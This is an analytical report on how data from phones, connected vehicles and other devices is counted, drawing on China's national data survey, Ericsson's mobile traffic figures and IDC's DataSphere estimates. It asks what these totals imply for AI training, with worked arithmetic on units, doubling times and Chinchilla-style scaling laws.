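# Measuring data from phones and connected vehicles as an input to AI development

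## What counts as data, and the terms needed to measure it

Phones, cars and connected household devices record large and growing amounts of data, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from data. Officials and journalists often combine these facts into the claim that growth in device data gives AI more of what it needs to improve. The Chinese National Data Administration's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）* (2025), which reports on a yearly national survey of data, lists as a main finding that data speeds up the development of AI. It also lists connected vehicles (vehicles with their own data connection, whether or not they can drive themselves) among the fastest-growing sources, with 29.28% more data in 2024 than in 2023. Yicai Global's *China to Generate 50 Zettabytes of Data This Year* (2025) repeated the point for business readers, with smart cars and drones in the headline.

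The administration offers thin support for its AI finding. It counted 238 newly registered AI services, 36% more companies developing or using AI, and 27.4% more "high-quality datasets". AI and data therefore grew in the same year, but this doesn't establish whether one caused the other. AI did cause some of the growth in data. According to the Fujian Provincial Government (2026), AI and system software produced 26.92 of the 52.26 zettabytes that China generated in 2025, overtaking the sensors of connected devices for the first time.

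People usually list data, algorithms and computing power as the three inputs to AI. The label "AI triad" comes from *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Financing the AI Triad* (2026) still uses it to sort out what poorer countries need to fund. Forecasters often use only two inputs, measuring computing power and attributing the rest of the improvement to "algorithmic progress". The blogger Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience, without detailed evidence, that much of the rest is progress in data. Even if Beren is right, that progress could come from better data rather than more data.

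### Five stages at which to count

Generated data is everything that a device's sensors and software produce, and the device discards most of it within seconds. Transmitted data crosses a network, either on the uplink (from device to network) or the downlink (from network to device). Stored data is held on a disk or chip. Selected data is the part that a developer picks out and cleans, and training data is what a model learns from.

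Suppose someone films a short video on a phone, and the file takes up 100 megabytes. The phone backs it up once, to a service where a million people later watch it. The camera's sensor produced far more than 100 megabytes, since the phone compresses the picture as it records, but this example counts the file size as the amount generated. The uplink carried 100 megabytes, and the downlink carried a million times that, or 100 terabytes. Two copies are stored, one on the phone and one on the service. A developer building a video dataset would want the clip once at most, and the training run might use a few shrunken frames of it. Counting the 100 terabytes of traffic as new material for AI would overstate the amount by a factor of a million.

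China's survey for 2025 includes at least a partial figure for each stage. Liu (2026) reported most of these figures in *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%*, an article in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, and the news site Huanqiu reported the traffic figure.

| Stage | China in 2025 | Growth on 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 52.26 ZB | 27.28% | Liu |
| Transmitted (between provinces only) | 2,949 EB | 19.01% | Huanqiu |
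| Stored (accumulated total) | 2.53 ZB | 21.05% | Liu |
| Selected ("high-quality datasets") | over 908 PB | 142.58% | Liu |
| Trained on | about 98 EB | 42.86% for training and inference together | Liu |

The last row is calculated by subtraction. Organisations used 199.48 exabytes of data for AI, of which 101.34 went to inference (running finished models). That leaves 98.14 exabytes for training, or about one part in 530 of the data the country generated.

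The amounts do not shrink at every stage, though, because the training figure is more than a hundred times the figure for selected data. Either most training data comes from collections without the official "high-quality" label, or companies count the same files each time they use them. The top row measures production, which the National Data Administration defines as the data that people and machines create, copy, capture and consume in a year. That is much broader than the new data that sensors and software produce, so the popular phone clip could count many times.

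Under the National Data Administration's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), the rule book for the survey, manufacturers report how many units are in use, how much data a unit produces per day at full load, and how many days a year it runs. Multiplying the three gives an estimate of the yearly total, since no one meters the devices. The estimate is probably too high, because few devices run at full load all day.

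### Units

A byte holds about one letter of English text, and a gigabyte is a billion bytes. The next units are the terabyte, petabyte (PB), exabyte (EB) and zettabyte (ZB), each a thousand times larger than the one before. A zettabyte is about a trillion gigabytes, according to the Digital China Summit (2026), which reports that China had 1.67 ZB of "active" data, meaning data that someone used at least once in the year.

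Some people use steps of 1,024 instead, because computers work in powers of two, and the difference is noticeable at this scale. The National Data Administration reports 31.31 terabytes of data per resident of China in 2024. Dividing that year's total of 41.06 ZB by a population of about 1.408 billion gives 29.2 terabytes in steps of 1,000 and 31.31 in steps of 1,024. The choice of step accounts for the whole 7% gap, which is nearly a third of the year's growth.

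Datasets can also be measured in units other than bytes, and there is no fixed rate for converting one unit into another. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, described a single driving dataset as 59.8 million clips, 447,000 hours, 5.6 million miles and 541 million training examples. That many clips at the stated 30 seconds each would make 498,000 hours, so some of them must be shorter. The mileage depends on speed, which averages about 12.5 miles per hour here; the same hours on a motorway would yield perhaps five times the distance.

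The number of examples depends on how engineers cut the recordings. Each of Waymo's examples covers 16 seconds, with 5 seconds of history and 11 for the model to predict. A new example starts every 1.5 seconds, so neighbouring examples mostly cover the same driving. Together the examples last 2.4 million hours, more than five times what the cars recorded. Halving the interval between starts would roughly double the number of examples without any more driving.

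Tokens are even harder to compare. A token is the smallest unit that a model reads or predicts. In a language model it is a word or part of a word, whereas a predicted token in Waymo's model represents a small movement by one road user. Each example holds 673 tokens of context and 176 of predicted movement, which puts the whole dataset at about 459 billion tokens. This total doesn't depend on the dataset's size in raw sensor bytes, because the model receives positions, speeds, road outlines and traffic light states, but no camera footage.

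A byte of text contains far more tokens than a byte of video. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a language model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is under 6 terabytes, less than a fifth of one resident's annual data in the Chinese survey.

### Flows, stocks and doubling times

A flow is the amount of data over a period, such as exabytes per month through a mobile network, while a stock is the amount accumulated by a given date. CGTN (2026) reported that China's data production in 2025 equalled nearly 30 times the storage capacity of all the country's computing centres. This does not show a shortage of storage, because it compares a year's flow with a fixed capacity and nobody intended to keep most of that data.

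Developers can train only on data that someone has kept, at least for long enough to process it. In 2024, China generated 41.06 ZB of data and put 1.15 ZB of new data into storage, under 3%. The stored total grew 20.81% to 2.09 ZB by the end of the year, so it was about 1.73 ZB at the start. Adding the new 1.15 ZB gives 2.88 ZB, so if the figures are measured on the same basis, owners deleted or overwrote about 0.8 ZB during the year. The stored total also includes duplicates, because the National Data Administration counts backups.

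Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. A quantity that multiplies by g each year is g^t times as large after t years. Setting g^t equal to 2 and taking natural logarithms (ln) gives

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln g

China's generated data grew by 22% in 2023, so g = 1.22. At that rate, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln 1.22 = 3.49 years, or about 42 months.

At 2025 growth rates, China's generated data would double in about 34 months, its stored data in 44, its data used for AI in 23, and its high-quality datasets in 9. The high-quality datasets have kept up that pace so far. GDN Online (2026) put them above 1,815 PB in August 2026, about twice the 2025 total. These doubling times assume that one year's growth rate will hold, which is doubtful for the high-quality datasets because they started so small. Still, those datasets grew about five times as fast as generated data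 in 2025, so the growth rate of generated data is a poor guide to theirs.

### From an amount of data to a better model

None of these counts reveals how much a model gains from more data. For that, researchers use scaling laws: formulas, fitted to many training runs, that link a model's error to its size, its training data and its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the training takes). Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted this one:

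L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. E is the floor, the loss that would remain for a perfect model with unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The term A/N^a is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^b is the penalty for limited training data. Fitting the equation to data gives the constants A, B, a and b. The exponents a and b determine how quickly each penalty shrinks as N or D grows.

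The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the fitted constants as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, a ≈ 0.34 and b ≈ 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is about 0.083 and the data penalty about 0.163. Doubling the tokens would cut the data penalty by 18%, to 0.134. Increasing them by 22%, one year's growth in the example above, would cut it by about 5%, but only if every additional byte became training data as useful as the existing data. Adding more text could lower the loss by at most 0.163, the entire data penalty.

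Size and data together fix the cost of training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues counted about two operations per parameter for each token that a model processes, in effect a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. That makes six in all, and training compute C follows:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

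For Chinchilla, the rule gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' budget of 5.76 × 10²³. It also fits an example in the European Commission's guidelines for AI providers, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, where 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The rule is an approximation, and counting operations differently changes the results. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponent linking loss to compute varied between 0.065 and 0.074 depending on which operations were counted.

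With C fixed, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. A model that is too large gets too little data to make use of its size, while one that is too small lacks the capacity to learn from all its data. The compute-optimal split between model size and tokens gives the lowest loss for that budget. Before 2022, developers mostly made their models too large. The language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, a quarter as large, outperformed it with the same compute and more than four times the data. Since then, the rule of thumb has been about 20 tokens per parameter. Model size and tokens grow in proportion, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended only 1.8 times the tokens.

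The best ratio is not always 20, and estimates differ on how it changes with compute. In *Skaling* (2026), a refinement of the formula, it falls slowly as compute grows, while in the refitted Chinchilla law it rises slightly. Many developers also deliberately use more data than the compute-optimal ratio implies because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, a small model with extra training is cheaper to run afterwards.

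D, like any other count of data, needs a label, because it can mean unique examples, tokens processed or epochs (complete passes through a dataset). *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) asks researchers to record which one they use. For Hoffmann and colleagues, the counts of unique and processed data were the same, because their models never went through the whole collection of text. When unique data is scarce and a model trains on the same tokens repeatedly, each repeat adds less, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives a version of the law that discounts repeats. Baniodeh and colleagues fitted the same general form to driving, but their D counts the overlapping 16-second windows, so doubling D does not necessarily mean doubling the miles driven.

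## Phone data measured in mobile networks

Transmitted data is easier to measure than generated data, because network equipment counts the bytes that pass through it. Each operator counts only the traffic on its own network, so any world total is an estimate. The best-known estimate appears in the Mobility Report, which Ericsson, a Swedish maker of mobile network equipment, publishes every June and November.

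In the third quarter of 2026, mobile networks worldwide carried 229 exabytes (EB) a month, 22% more than a year earlier, according to The Bubble's *Ericsson Mobility Report November 2026* (2026), a reprint of Ericsson's press release. This total includes fixed wireless access (FWA), home or office broadband delivered over a mobile network. Ericsson expects the average smartphone to use 25 gigabytes a month by the end of 2026.

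### How Ericsson makes the estimate

Ericsson regularly measures traffic in about 100 live networks. Ericsson (2026) says they cover all major regions and form a representative base for estimating the world total. It also counts 838 4G networks worldwide, so most networks are outside the sample, although the sampled ones may carry a disproportionately large share of the traffic. Ericsson also uses historical data from other sources, which it checks against its own measurements. Its description of the method gives no margin of error and omits the formula for scaling up the sample, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

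Ericsson projects six years ahead from that baseline. It considers economic and user trends, the maturity of each market, technical advances, other analysts' reports and its own assumptions. The figure for each year is an estimate for December alone. Multiplying it by 12 overstates the year's traffic, because traffic was lower earlier in the year.

The total misses much of what phones send and receive. A phone on home or office Wi-Fi usually uses a fixed line, so its data doesn't count as mobile traffic unless the Wi-Fi router itself runs on fixed wireless access (FWA). Ericsson puts fixed traffic at 380 EB a month at the end of 2025, against 203 EB for mobile networks, so fixed lines carried about 65% of the two combined. The consultancy Analysys Mason puts the fixed share at 84% in *Fixed Network Data Traffic*. The two firms may separate fixed from mobile traffic differently, and neither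 figure separates phones from the televisions and laptops on the same Wi-Fi. The mobile total also excludes data that stays on the phone, such as photos nobody uploads and readings from motion sensors.

Excluding FWA, smartphones accounted for 143 of the 146 EB of monthly mobile data traffic at the end of 2025, and laptops, mobile routers and tablets for nearly all the rest. Ericsson's table has no separate row for cars or other connected machines, although the company counts about 4.5 billion connections for them.

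### Comparison with national counts

The American trade association CTIA, which surveys the wireless industry each year, counted 159.3 trillion megabytes of data in 2025, as reported in IEEE Techblog's *CTIA* (2026). That is 159.3 EB for the year, or 13.3 EB a month. Ericsson estimates 11 EB a month for all of North America in December 2025. CTIA's figure is higher, although it should be lower because it covers only the United States and averages over a year of rising traffic.

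Fixed wireless access (FWA) probably explains the gap. Ericsson's regional figures exclude it, since they add up to roughly the 146 EB world total without FWA. The three largest American operators together have over 17 million FWA lines. The average FWA line worldwide carries about 308 gigabytes a month, 14 times as much as the average smartphone. At 308 gigabytes each, the American lines would carry about 5 EB a month.

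CTIA's growth rate fell from 35% in 2023 and 32% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. Ericsson's estimate for North America rose about 26% during 2025, from 8.7 to 11 EB, but because those figures are rounded, the unrounded increase could be anywhere from 20% to 33%. The two sources are therefore compatible, but only at the bottom of that range.

Ericsson estimates mobile data traffic in mainland China at 38 EB a month in December 2025, up 19% in a year. The National Data Administration's figure for data sent between provinces also grew by 19%, to 2,949 EB for the year. That is more than six times Ericsson's monthly estimate multiplied by 12, even though it leaves out traffic within each province, so it must include much more than mobile data.

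*Blowing up on earth and into space* (2026), a market review by the research firm Enders Analysis, reports that British traffic grew by 17% in the third quarter of 2025. Ericsson's rounded figures for Western Europe imply growth of about 21% over that year. *Growth in mobile data traffic*, a page by the Swiss communications regulator ComCom, does not provide a similar independent check because it illustrates the world trend with Ericsson's own data.

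National figures may also have led Ericsson to correct its past totals. After regulators and operators in populous countries reported low traffic for late 2023, Ericsson lowered its figure for the third quarter of that year from over 140 EB a month to about 130, as Light Reading's *Ericsson lops exabytes off stats and shows why telcos don't spend* (2024) describes. It also revised its figures back to 2022. A cut of about 7% is a third of a year's growth at the present rate, so revisions in a later edition could easily erase a change of one or two percentage points in the growth rate.

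### Growth since 2018

Mobile traffic used to grow much faster. Growth peaked at 95% a year in 2018, according to Light Reading. It was just under 70% by the third quarter of 2019 and around 50% in 2020, according to IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* (2026). It was down to 25% in early 2024 and below 20% in early 2025. Since then it has risen slightly, reaching 22% in the first quarter of 2026. Ericsson's *Continued strong growth of mobile network data traffic in Q2 2026* (2026) reports 23% for the second quarter, and the rate was 22% in the third.

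Networks can add more traffic even as the percentage growth rate falls. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, they added about 41 EB a month, more than the total of just over 30 EB a month they carried in the second quarter of 2019.

Analysys Mason's *Navigating data traffic* reports that traffic growth has fallen every year since 2020 in every major region except North America. William Webb, a former executive at the British regulator Ofcom, says in Light Reading's article that growth is slowing because people who already watch video in all their free moments have little more to download. He expects use to level off by 2027. That now looks too early, since Ericsson expects data per smartphone to rise 14% during 2026, from 22 to 25 gigabytes.

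The recent pickup in traffic growth is harder to explain. Ericsson attributes it mainly to India and North America, with more smartphones in use and more video traffic on each. Rupert Wood of Analysys Mason also sees faster growth in many countries from the second half of 2025, but rules out AI as the driver (Wood, 2026, *The growth rate in mobile traffic has picked up*).

FWA accounts for much of the growth, though not necessarily for the change in its rate. Monthly traffic rose by 37 EB during 2025, and FWA supplied 14 EB of that. Excluding FWA, traffic grew by 19% that year instead of 22%. Some of the FWA traffic moved from fixed networks. When a household replaces its cable connection with FWA, the films it was already watching start to count as mobile traffic. Marsden (2026), in *Why Mobile May Need More Spectrum*, argues that how fast mobile traffic grows is likely to depend more on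 such switching than on new uses of data.

Ericsson expects growth to slow again. Its November 2026 forecast for 2032 is 373 EB a month without FWA, 2.2 times the level at the end of 2026, and 582 EB with it, 2.4 times the level. Over six years, the yearly growth factors are

with FWA: 2.4^(1/6) ≈ 1.157, or about 16% a year

without FWA: 2.2^(1/6) ≈ 1.140, or about 14% a year

Traffic doubles in about 42 months at 22% annual growth and in about 57 months at 16%. Ericsson expects data per smartphone to grow even more slowly, from 25 to 46 gigabytes a month, or about 11% a year.

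### How earlier forecasts turned out

Ericsson's early forecasts of mobile data traffic were too low. In 2011 it expected 4G traffic per smartphone to reach 0.8 gigabytes a month by 2016, but the actual figure was 1.9, according to 6GWorld's *Ericsson Report Sheds Light on Mobility Progress Over the Decade* (2021). In 2015 it forecast 8.5 gigabytes per user for 2021, and the actual figure was 11.4.

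Later forecasts were too high, and the one from November 2023 was much too high. Ericsson (2024) reprints the key figures from that edition, including a forecast of 403 EB a month in 2029, which is more than the company now expects in 2032 (both figures exclude FWA). The 2023 table lists FWA separately at 159 EB and gives a total of 563 EB. If traffic follows the current forecast at an even pace, it will reach about 250 EB without FWA at the end of 2029, 38% less than Ericsson expected in 2023. Reaching 403 EB by then would require growth of about 33% a year.

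Part of the error came from a starting estimate that was too high. Ericsson first estimated 130 EB for the end of 2023, excluding FWA. In June 2026 it estimated 123 EB for the end of 2024, lower than its original figure for 2023.

Ericsson has published its own review, comparing its 2019 forecast for 2025 with the results. IEEE Techblog reports that the forecast without FWA was 160 EB and the actual figure was 146 EB. With FWA, the forecast was 213 EB and the actual figure was 203 EB. Ericsson calls the differences modest and attributes them to new devices and augmented-reality services that did not catch on as expected. Choosing the 2019 forecast is flattering, because the 2023 edition was further off after only two years. Steady growth towards its forecast of 403 EB would have meant about 190 EB at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 23% lower.

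The forecasts fell further before they began to rise again. The June 2025 edition, covered in TelecomLead's *Ericsson Mobility Report* (2025), forecast 280 EB for 2030, excluding FWA.

| Edition | Year forecast | EB a month without FWA | EB a month with FWA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 2025 | 160 | 213 | IEEE Techblog |
| November 2023 | 2029 | 403 | 563 | Ericsson |
| June 2025 | 2030 | 280 | 430 | TelecomLead |
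| June 2026 | 2031 | 328 | 515 | Ericsson |
| November 2026 | 2032 | 373 | 582 | The Bubble |

Light Reading points out that equipment makers need traffic growth because it gives operators a reason to buy. That gives equipment makers a motive to forecast high, but it can't explain the forecasts that were too low. Forecasters could have made both errors by assuming that recent growth would continue, which would give forecasts that were too low while phone video was taking off and too high once growth slowed.

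Other forecasts don't resolve the question. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association, expects over 5,400 EB in 2030, or 450 EB a month. If that figure includes FWA, it is close to Ericsson's June 2025 forecast. If it excludes FWA, it is 60% higher than Ericsson's equivalent. CTIA projects that American demand will roughly quadruple by 2032, which is about 22% a year from 2025. Ericsson forecasts that North American traffic without FWA will grow 13% a year to 2031.

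### Uplink as a measure of new data

Even a perfect count of mobile traffic would be a poor measure of new data for AI, because most of the traffic is video that people are watching. Telecompaper's *Global mobile data traffic up 22% in Q3, FWA to drive growth* (2026) reports Ericsson's estimate that video will make up 77% of mobile data traffic by the end of 2026. About 90% of all traffic is downlink, and much of that is copies of the same videos. An extra hour of viewing adds to the total, but the only new data it creates for a model to learn from is a small record of what the person watched.

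The uplink is a better proxy because it carries the photos, video clips, speech, messages and locations that devices send. At 10% of 229 EB, it comes to about 23 EB a month. The 90:10 ratio is rounded, and a true uplink share of 8% or 12% would give 18 or 27 EB. The average smartphone uses 25 gigabytes a month, so a 10% share would be 2.5 gigabytes. According to Ericsson, a high-definition video call sends 1 to 3 megabits per second. At 2 megabits per second, that monthly uplink would cover less than three hours of calls.

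Uplink traffic still overstates new data in some ways, because it includes video calls that nobody records, the same photo sent to several friends, and the short acknowledgements that a phone sends while downloading a film. It also excludes everything that phones upload over Wi-Fi, which may include most photo backups, since many people set their phones to back up only over Wi-Fi. Uplink traffic measures only transmitted data, and AI developers never receive most of that data.

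Ericsson's measurements suggest that uplink traffic is growing faster than downlink traffic. In the June 2026 edition, Ericsson compared uplink and downlink growth at 55 operators during 2025. Uplink grew faster at 43 of them, and at 17 its growth rate was more than 1.5 times the downlink rate. Ericsson attributes the difference to better phone cameras, short clips, live streaming and cloud storage. Ericsson doesn't address FWA in this comparison, and it counts operators without weighting them by traffic, so the results don't give a growth rate for the world's uplink traffic.

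Ericsson's *The network for AI experiences* predicts that downlink traffic will grow 15% a year and uplink traffic 30%. If uplink starts at 10% of the total, six years at those rates would raise its share to about 19%. The forecast depends heavily on devices and AI services that few people use yet.

### Traffic from generative AI

Ericsson found that generative AI apps' share of traffic on one operator's network rose from 0.06% to 0.31% in 18 months. IEEE Techblog reports that the latest measurement covered 29 apps during one week in late September and early October 2026, and that ChatGPT produced about 70% of the AI traffic. The earlier 0.06% figure applies only to that network, although TelecomLead reported it as worldwide. Ericsson warns against assuming the same growth elsewhere.

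These figures support Wood's view that AI didn't cause the recent pickup. If the operator's total traffic grew at the worldwide rate of 22% a year, it rose by about 35% over the 18 months. AI traffic would then have grown about sevenfold but accounted for only about 1% of the increase. A count of 29 apps can miss indirect effects, such as people spending longer on social media because AI-made videos fill their feeds.

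Uplink made up about 30% of AI traffic in 2026, up from 25% a year earlier, whereas it usually makes up 10% of a network's total traffic. If the same is true of this network, AI apps would still account for less than 1% of its uplink.

Smart glasses could add much more per person. In the June 2026 edition, Ericsson and the chip company Qualcomm consider an app that films a few compressed frames per second for an hour a day so that an AI assistant can later recall what the wearer saw. They estimate that the app could upload tens of gigabytes a month, many times what a phone now sends over mobile networks. Manufacturers shipped only about 10 million pairs of smart glasses in 2025. If each of those pairs uploaded 20 gigabytes a month, together they would add 0.2 EB a month, or about 1% of current uplink traffic.

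Ericsson also modelled uplink traffic in a typical city under three levels of AI use. Between 2025 and 2031, traffic triples in the middle scenario (about 20% growth a year) and grows fivefold in the highest (about 31% a year). For the middle scenario, Ericsson assumed that 43% of subscribers use an AI assistant on their phones for ten minutes a day, and that smaller numbers use smart glasses, AI companions and AI games.

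The result depends on how much data those minutes involve. Ericsson assumes an average uplink of 1.5 megabits per second across the applications, which is the data rate of a video call and far more than typing a question uses. Ten minutes at that rate is about 112 megabytes. That is more than the average phone sent in a whole day at the end of 2025, which was about 72 megabytes if a tenth of its traffic is again taken as uplink. For AI to increase the uplink as much as Ericsson's middle scenario suggests, many people would have to show their assistants live video every day.

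## Estimates of all the data the world creates

Network equipment can count traffic, but nothing counts all the data that the world's devices produce. Most headlines about zettabytes come from the Global DataSphere, a model that the market research company International Data Corporation (IDC) updates every year. IDC's chief executive presented its latest public figures in April 2026. Larini, in *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, put the world's data at 6.9 petabytes a second in 2025 and 17.1 in 2029. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the yearly totals are

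2025: 6.9 PB × 31.536 million ≈ 218 ZB

2029: 17.1 PB × 31.536 million ≈ 539 ZB

The 2029 total is 2.48 times the 2025 total, which implies growth of about 25% a year (2.48^(1/4) ≈ 1.25) and a doubling time of about 37 months. Larini took both totals from a forecast that IDC published in May 2025, so the 2025 total is also a projection.

### How IDC builds the total

IDC counts all the data that people and machines create, capture, replicate or consume in a year, so one photo can count several times. The total includes sensor readings that exist for only a few milliseconds.

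Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning (2018), in *The Digitization of the World*, an IDC white paper, outline the method on a single page near the end. IDC first estimates how many devices are in use in each of more than 70 categories, by region and by industry. The categories cover phones, televisions, servers, medical scanners and surveillance cameras, as well as the small computers inside cars and petrol pumps. For each category, IDC then calculates how much data the devices create or capture, and how much they copy or consume. Adding up the results gives the world total. In simplified form, each category contributes

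devices in use × (new data per device + copied and consumed data per device)

The page gives none of the data rates, which affect the result as much as the device counts do. If a billion surveillance cameras each recorded 2 megabits per second all year, each would produce 7.9 terabytes, for a total of 7.9 ZB. At 4 megabits per second, the total would double. Uncompressed high-definition video takes about 1,500 megabits per second, and at that rate the same cameras would produce nearly 6,000 ZB. That is many times IDC's total for all data, so IDC presumably counts video after compression.

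IDC publishes its headline totals for free but charges for the details. The methodology for the forecast that Larini used is in the paid report (IDC, 2025), which is 22 pages long and costs $7,500 for one reader. The nine-page guide to IDC's categories costs another $7,500. Journalists and officials who quote the totals have mostly seen only the free summaries, so they can't check the device counts or data rates. IDC nevertheless promotes the series as the "de facto source" for the volume of data generated each year, and the series has no obvious rival.

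Seagate, which makes hard drives, sponsored the 2018 white paper and has a commercial interest in its conclusion that manufacturers must ship over 22 ZB of storage capacity between 2018 and 2025 to keep up. The sponsorship probably didn't inflate the projected growth rate much, though, because IDC has forecast similar growth in announcements with no named sponsor.

### The totals since 2018

Reinsel and colleagues estimated that the world created 33 zettabytes (ZB) of data in 2018 and forecast 175 ZB for 2025. In May 2020, IDC expected more than 59 ZB for that year. In March 2021, IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate* raised the 2020 estimate to 64.2 ZB and forecast growth of 23% a year to 2025, which works out to about 181 ZB in that year.

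| Year | World total | When IDC published it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 33 ZB | November 2018 | Reinsel and colleagues |
| 2020 | 64.2 ZB | March 2021 | IDC |
| 2025 | 175 ZB | November 2018 | Reinsel and colleagues |
| 2025 | about 181 ZB (calculated) | March 2021 | IDC |
| 2025 | about 218 ZB (calculated) | May 2025 | Larini |
| 2029 | about 539 ZB (calculated) | May 2025 | Larini |

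Going from 33 to 64.2 ZB in two years would require growth of 39% a year, well above the forecast. IDC attributes the unusual growth in 2020 to people working, learning and entertaining themselves at home during the pandemic. But IDC also changed some of the model's assumptions and calculations in the 2021 edition, so part of the jump may come from the new method, and the public figures don't separate the two effects.

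IDC's forecasts for 2025 have risen over time, and the latest is 24% above the one from 2018. This doesn't show that the 2018 forecast was too low, because the latest figure comes from a newer version of the same model. Ericsson, by contrast, had to cut its mobile traffic forecasts, but it can at least compare them with measured traffic.

The forecasts look much worse when they are compared with the wrong quantity. IDC predicted in 2012 that the world would create 40 ZB of data in 2020, including data that nobody keeps. It later estimated the 2020 total at 64.2 ZB, which suggests that the forecast was too low. StorageNewsletter's *Total WW Storage Data at 6.8ZB in 2020, Up 17% From 2019* (2020) found a large miss, but it compared the forecast with 6.8 ZB, which was a figure for storage and not for all data created that year.

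A mistake about growth rates matters more for anyone using these totals to predict AI progress. Datanami's *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says* reported the 2018 forecast as a "robust 61% compound annual growth rate". The total increase from 33 to 175 ZB is 430%, and dividing 430 by seven years gives 61, which is probably where the number came from. But compound growth builds on the previous year's total, so the correct calculation takes a seventh root:

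(175/33)^(1/7) ≈ 1.27, or about 27% a year

A chart in the white paper also gives a growth rate of 27% a year. At 61% a year, the total would have reached about 925 ZB by 2025, doubling every 17 months instead of every 35. Checking a source's growth rate against its start and end figures can reveal this kind of mismatch.

### Only one item in ten is original

Most of the DataSphere consists of copies. In 2020, IDC estimated the ratio of unique data (created and captured) to replicated data (copied and consumed) at roughly 1 to 9, and expected it to reach 1 to 10 by 2024. Larini's slides also describe one item in ten as original and the rest as "mostly regurgitation". At that share, about 22 of the 218 ZB in 2025 were original.

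For AI training, the amount of original data is a better starting point than the total, because copies give a model nothing new to learn from. Original data also grows more slowly than the total. If the total grew 26% a year, as IDC forecast in 2020, and the ratio of original to copied data went from 1:9 to 1:10 over four years, original data would grow about 23% a year. David Reinsel, who then ran the DataSphere research at IDC, said that consuming and analysing data drove growth more than creating it did.

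Even 22 ZB is a poor measure of AI input. A camera pointed at an empty car park all night makes original data, but a model would learn hardly anything new from it. AI also produces data that counts towards the total. IDC lists AI among the drivers of growth in its 2025 forecast, and the 2026 guide to its categories has a heading for generative and agentic AI. Reinsel also counted repeated processing of the same data as a source of growth. If that includes training runs, a developer who passes the same files through a model several times adds to the DataSphere without collecting new data. Predicting AI progress from the total would then be partly circular, because the total would include AI activity.

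Most of this copying must happen outside public networks. Ericsson estimates that fixed and mobile networks together carried 583 EB a month at the end of 2025, or about 7 ZB a year, which is about 3% of IDC's total. The remaining copies would have to come from broadcasts, transfers inside data centres and processing inside devices. This is possible, since IDC's model includes digital television and computer servers, but no public measurement confirms it.

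IDC estimated that less than 2% of the new data from 2020 was kept into 2021, which is at most 1.3 ZB. The rest was not kept after use, or was stored temporarily until newer data overwrote it. Taking 2% of the tenth that is original would not give a sensible estimate of the original data in storage, because people may be more likely to keep originals than copies, and they often keep several copies of the files they value.

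IDC also expected storage capacity to grow more slowly than data creation. Capacity was 6.7 ZB in 2020, and IDC forecast that it would grow 19.2% a year to 2025, compared with 23% for the DataSphere. Companies were being told to save more data for future analysis, but IDC found that the cost of storage was holding them back.

### Data from connected devices

IDC separately estimates the data generated by the internet of things, which covers connected cameras, machines, appliances, wearables, medical devices and vehicles. The categories it lists do not include phones. IDC's *Growth in Connected IoT Devices Expected to Generate 79.4ZB of Data* (2019) forecast that 41.6 billion such devices would generate 79.4 ZB in 2025. The white paper had forecast over 90 ZB seven months earlier.

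Video surveillance cameras produce most of the data from connected devices, according to an IDC blog post, although industrial, automotive and navigation devices are the largest group by number. A camera can record all day, whereas a sensor that reports a machine's temperature sends only a few bytes at a time. Growth in the number of connected devices is therefore a poor guide to growth in their data, unless the new devices have cameras.

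The blog post also gives a different device count for 2025: 55.9 billion, or more than 150 billion including the small radio tags that shops and warehouses attach to goods. The lower count is a third higher than the one in the 2019 announcement, yet the data total is still 79.4 ZB. IDC may have broadened its definition to include many devices that produce little data, but without the detailed tables, a reader can't tell which devices it added or how much data it assigned to them.

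The device estimate is also hard to reconcile with the one-in-ten share. Converge Digest's *IDC* (2019) gives the growth rate behind the forecast as 28.7% a year from 2018. Working backwards from 79.4 ZB gives about 13.6 ZB in 2018 and 22 ZB in 2020. But a tenth of IDC's total for 2020 is only about 6 ZB, which should include original data from every source, including phones and computers. Either the device estimate includes copies and processed versions of recordings, or IDC changed its assumptions between the two editions. The 79.4 ZB is therefore not a reliable estimate of original sensor data.

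IDC has since published a device forecast for 2024 to 2028. It groups navigation devices with cars and other transport and separates these from industrial machines, which would make it more useful for studying vehicles. IDC provides the figures only in the paid report.

### China's national survey

China's government surveys organisations directly every year. The latest survey, released in April 2026, puts China's total for 2025 at 52.26 ZB, which the opening section broke down by stage. GMT8 Press' *National Data Resource Survey Report (2025) released* reproduces the announcement, which reports growth of 27.28%, up from 25% the year before. IDC forecasts about the same growth rate for the world's data.

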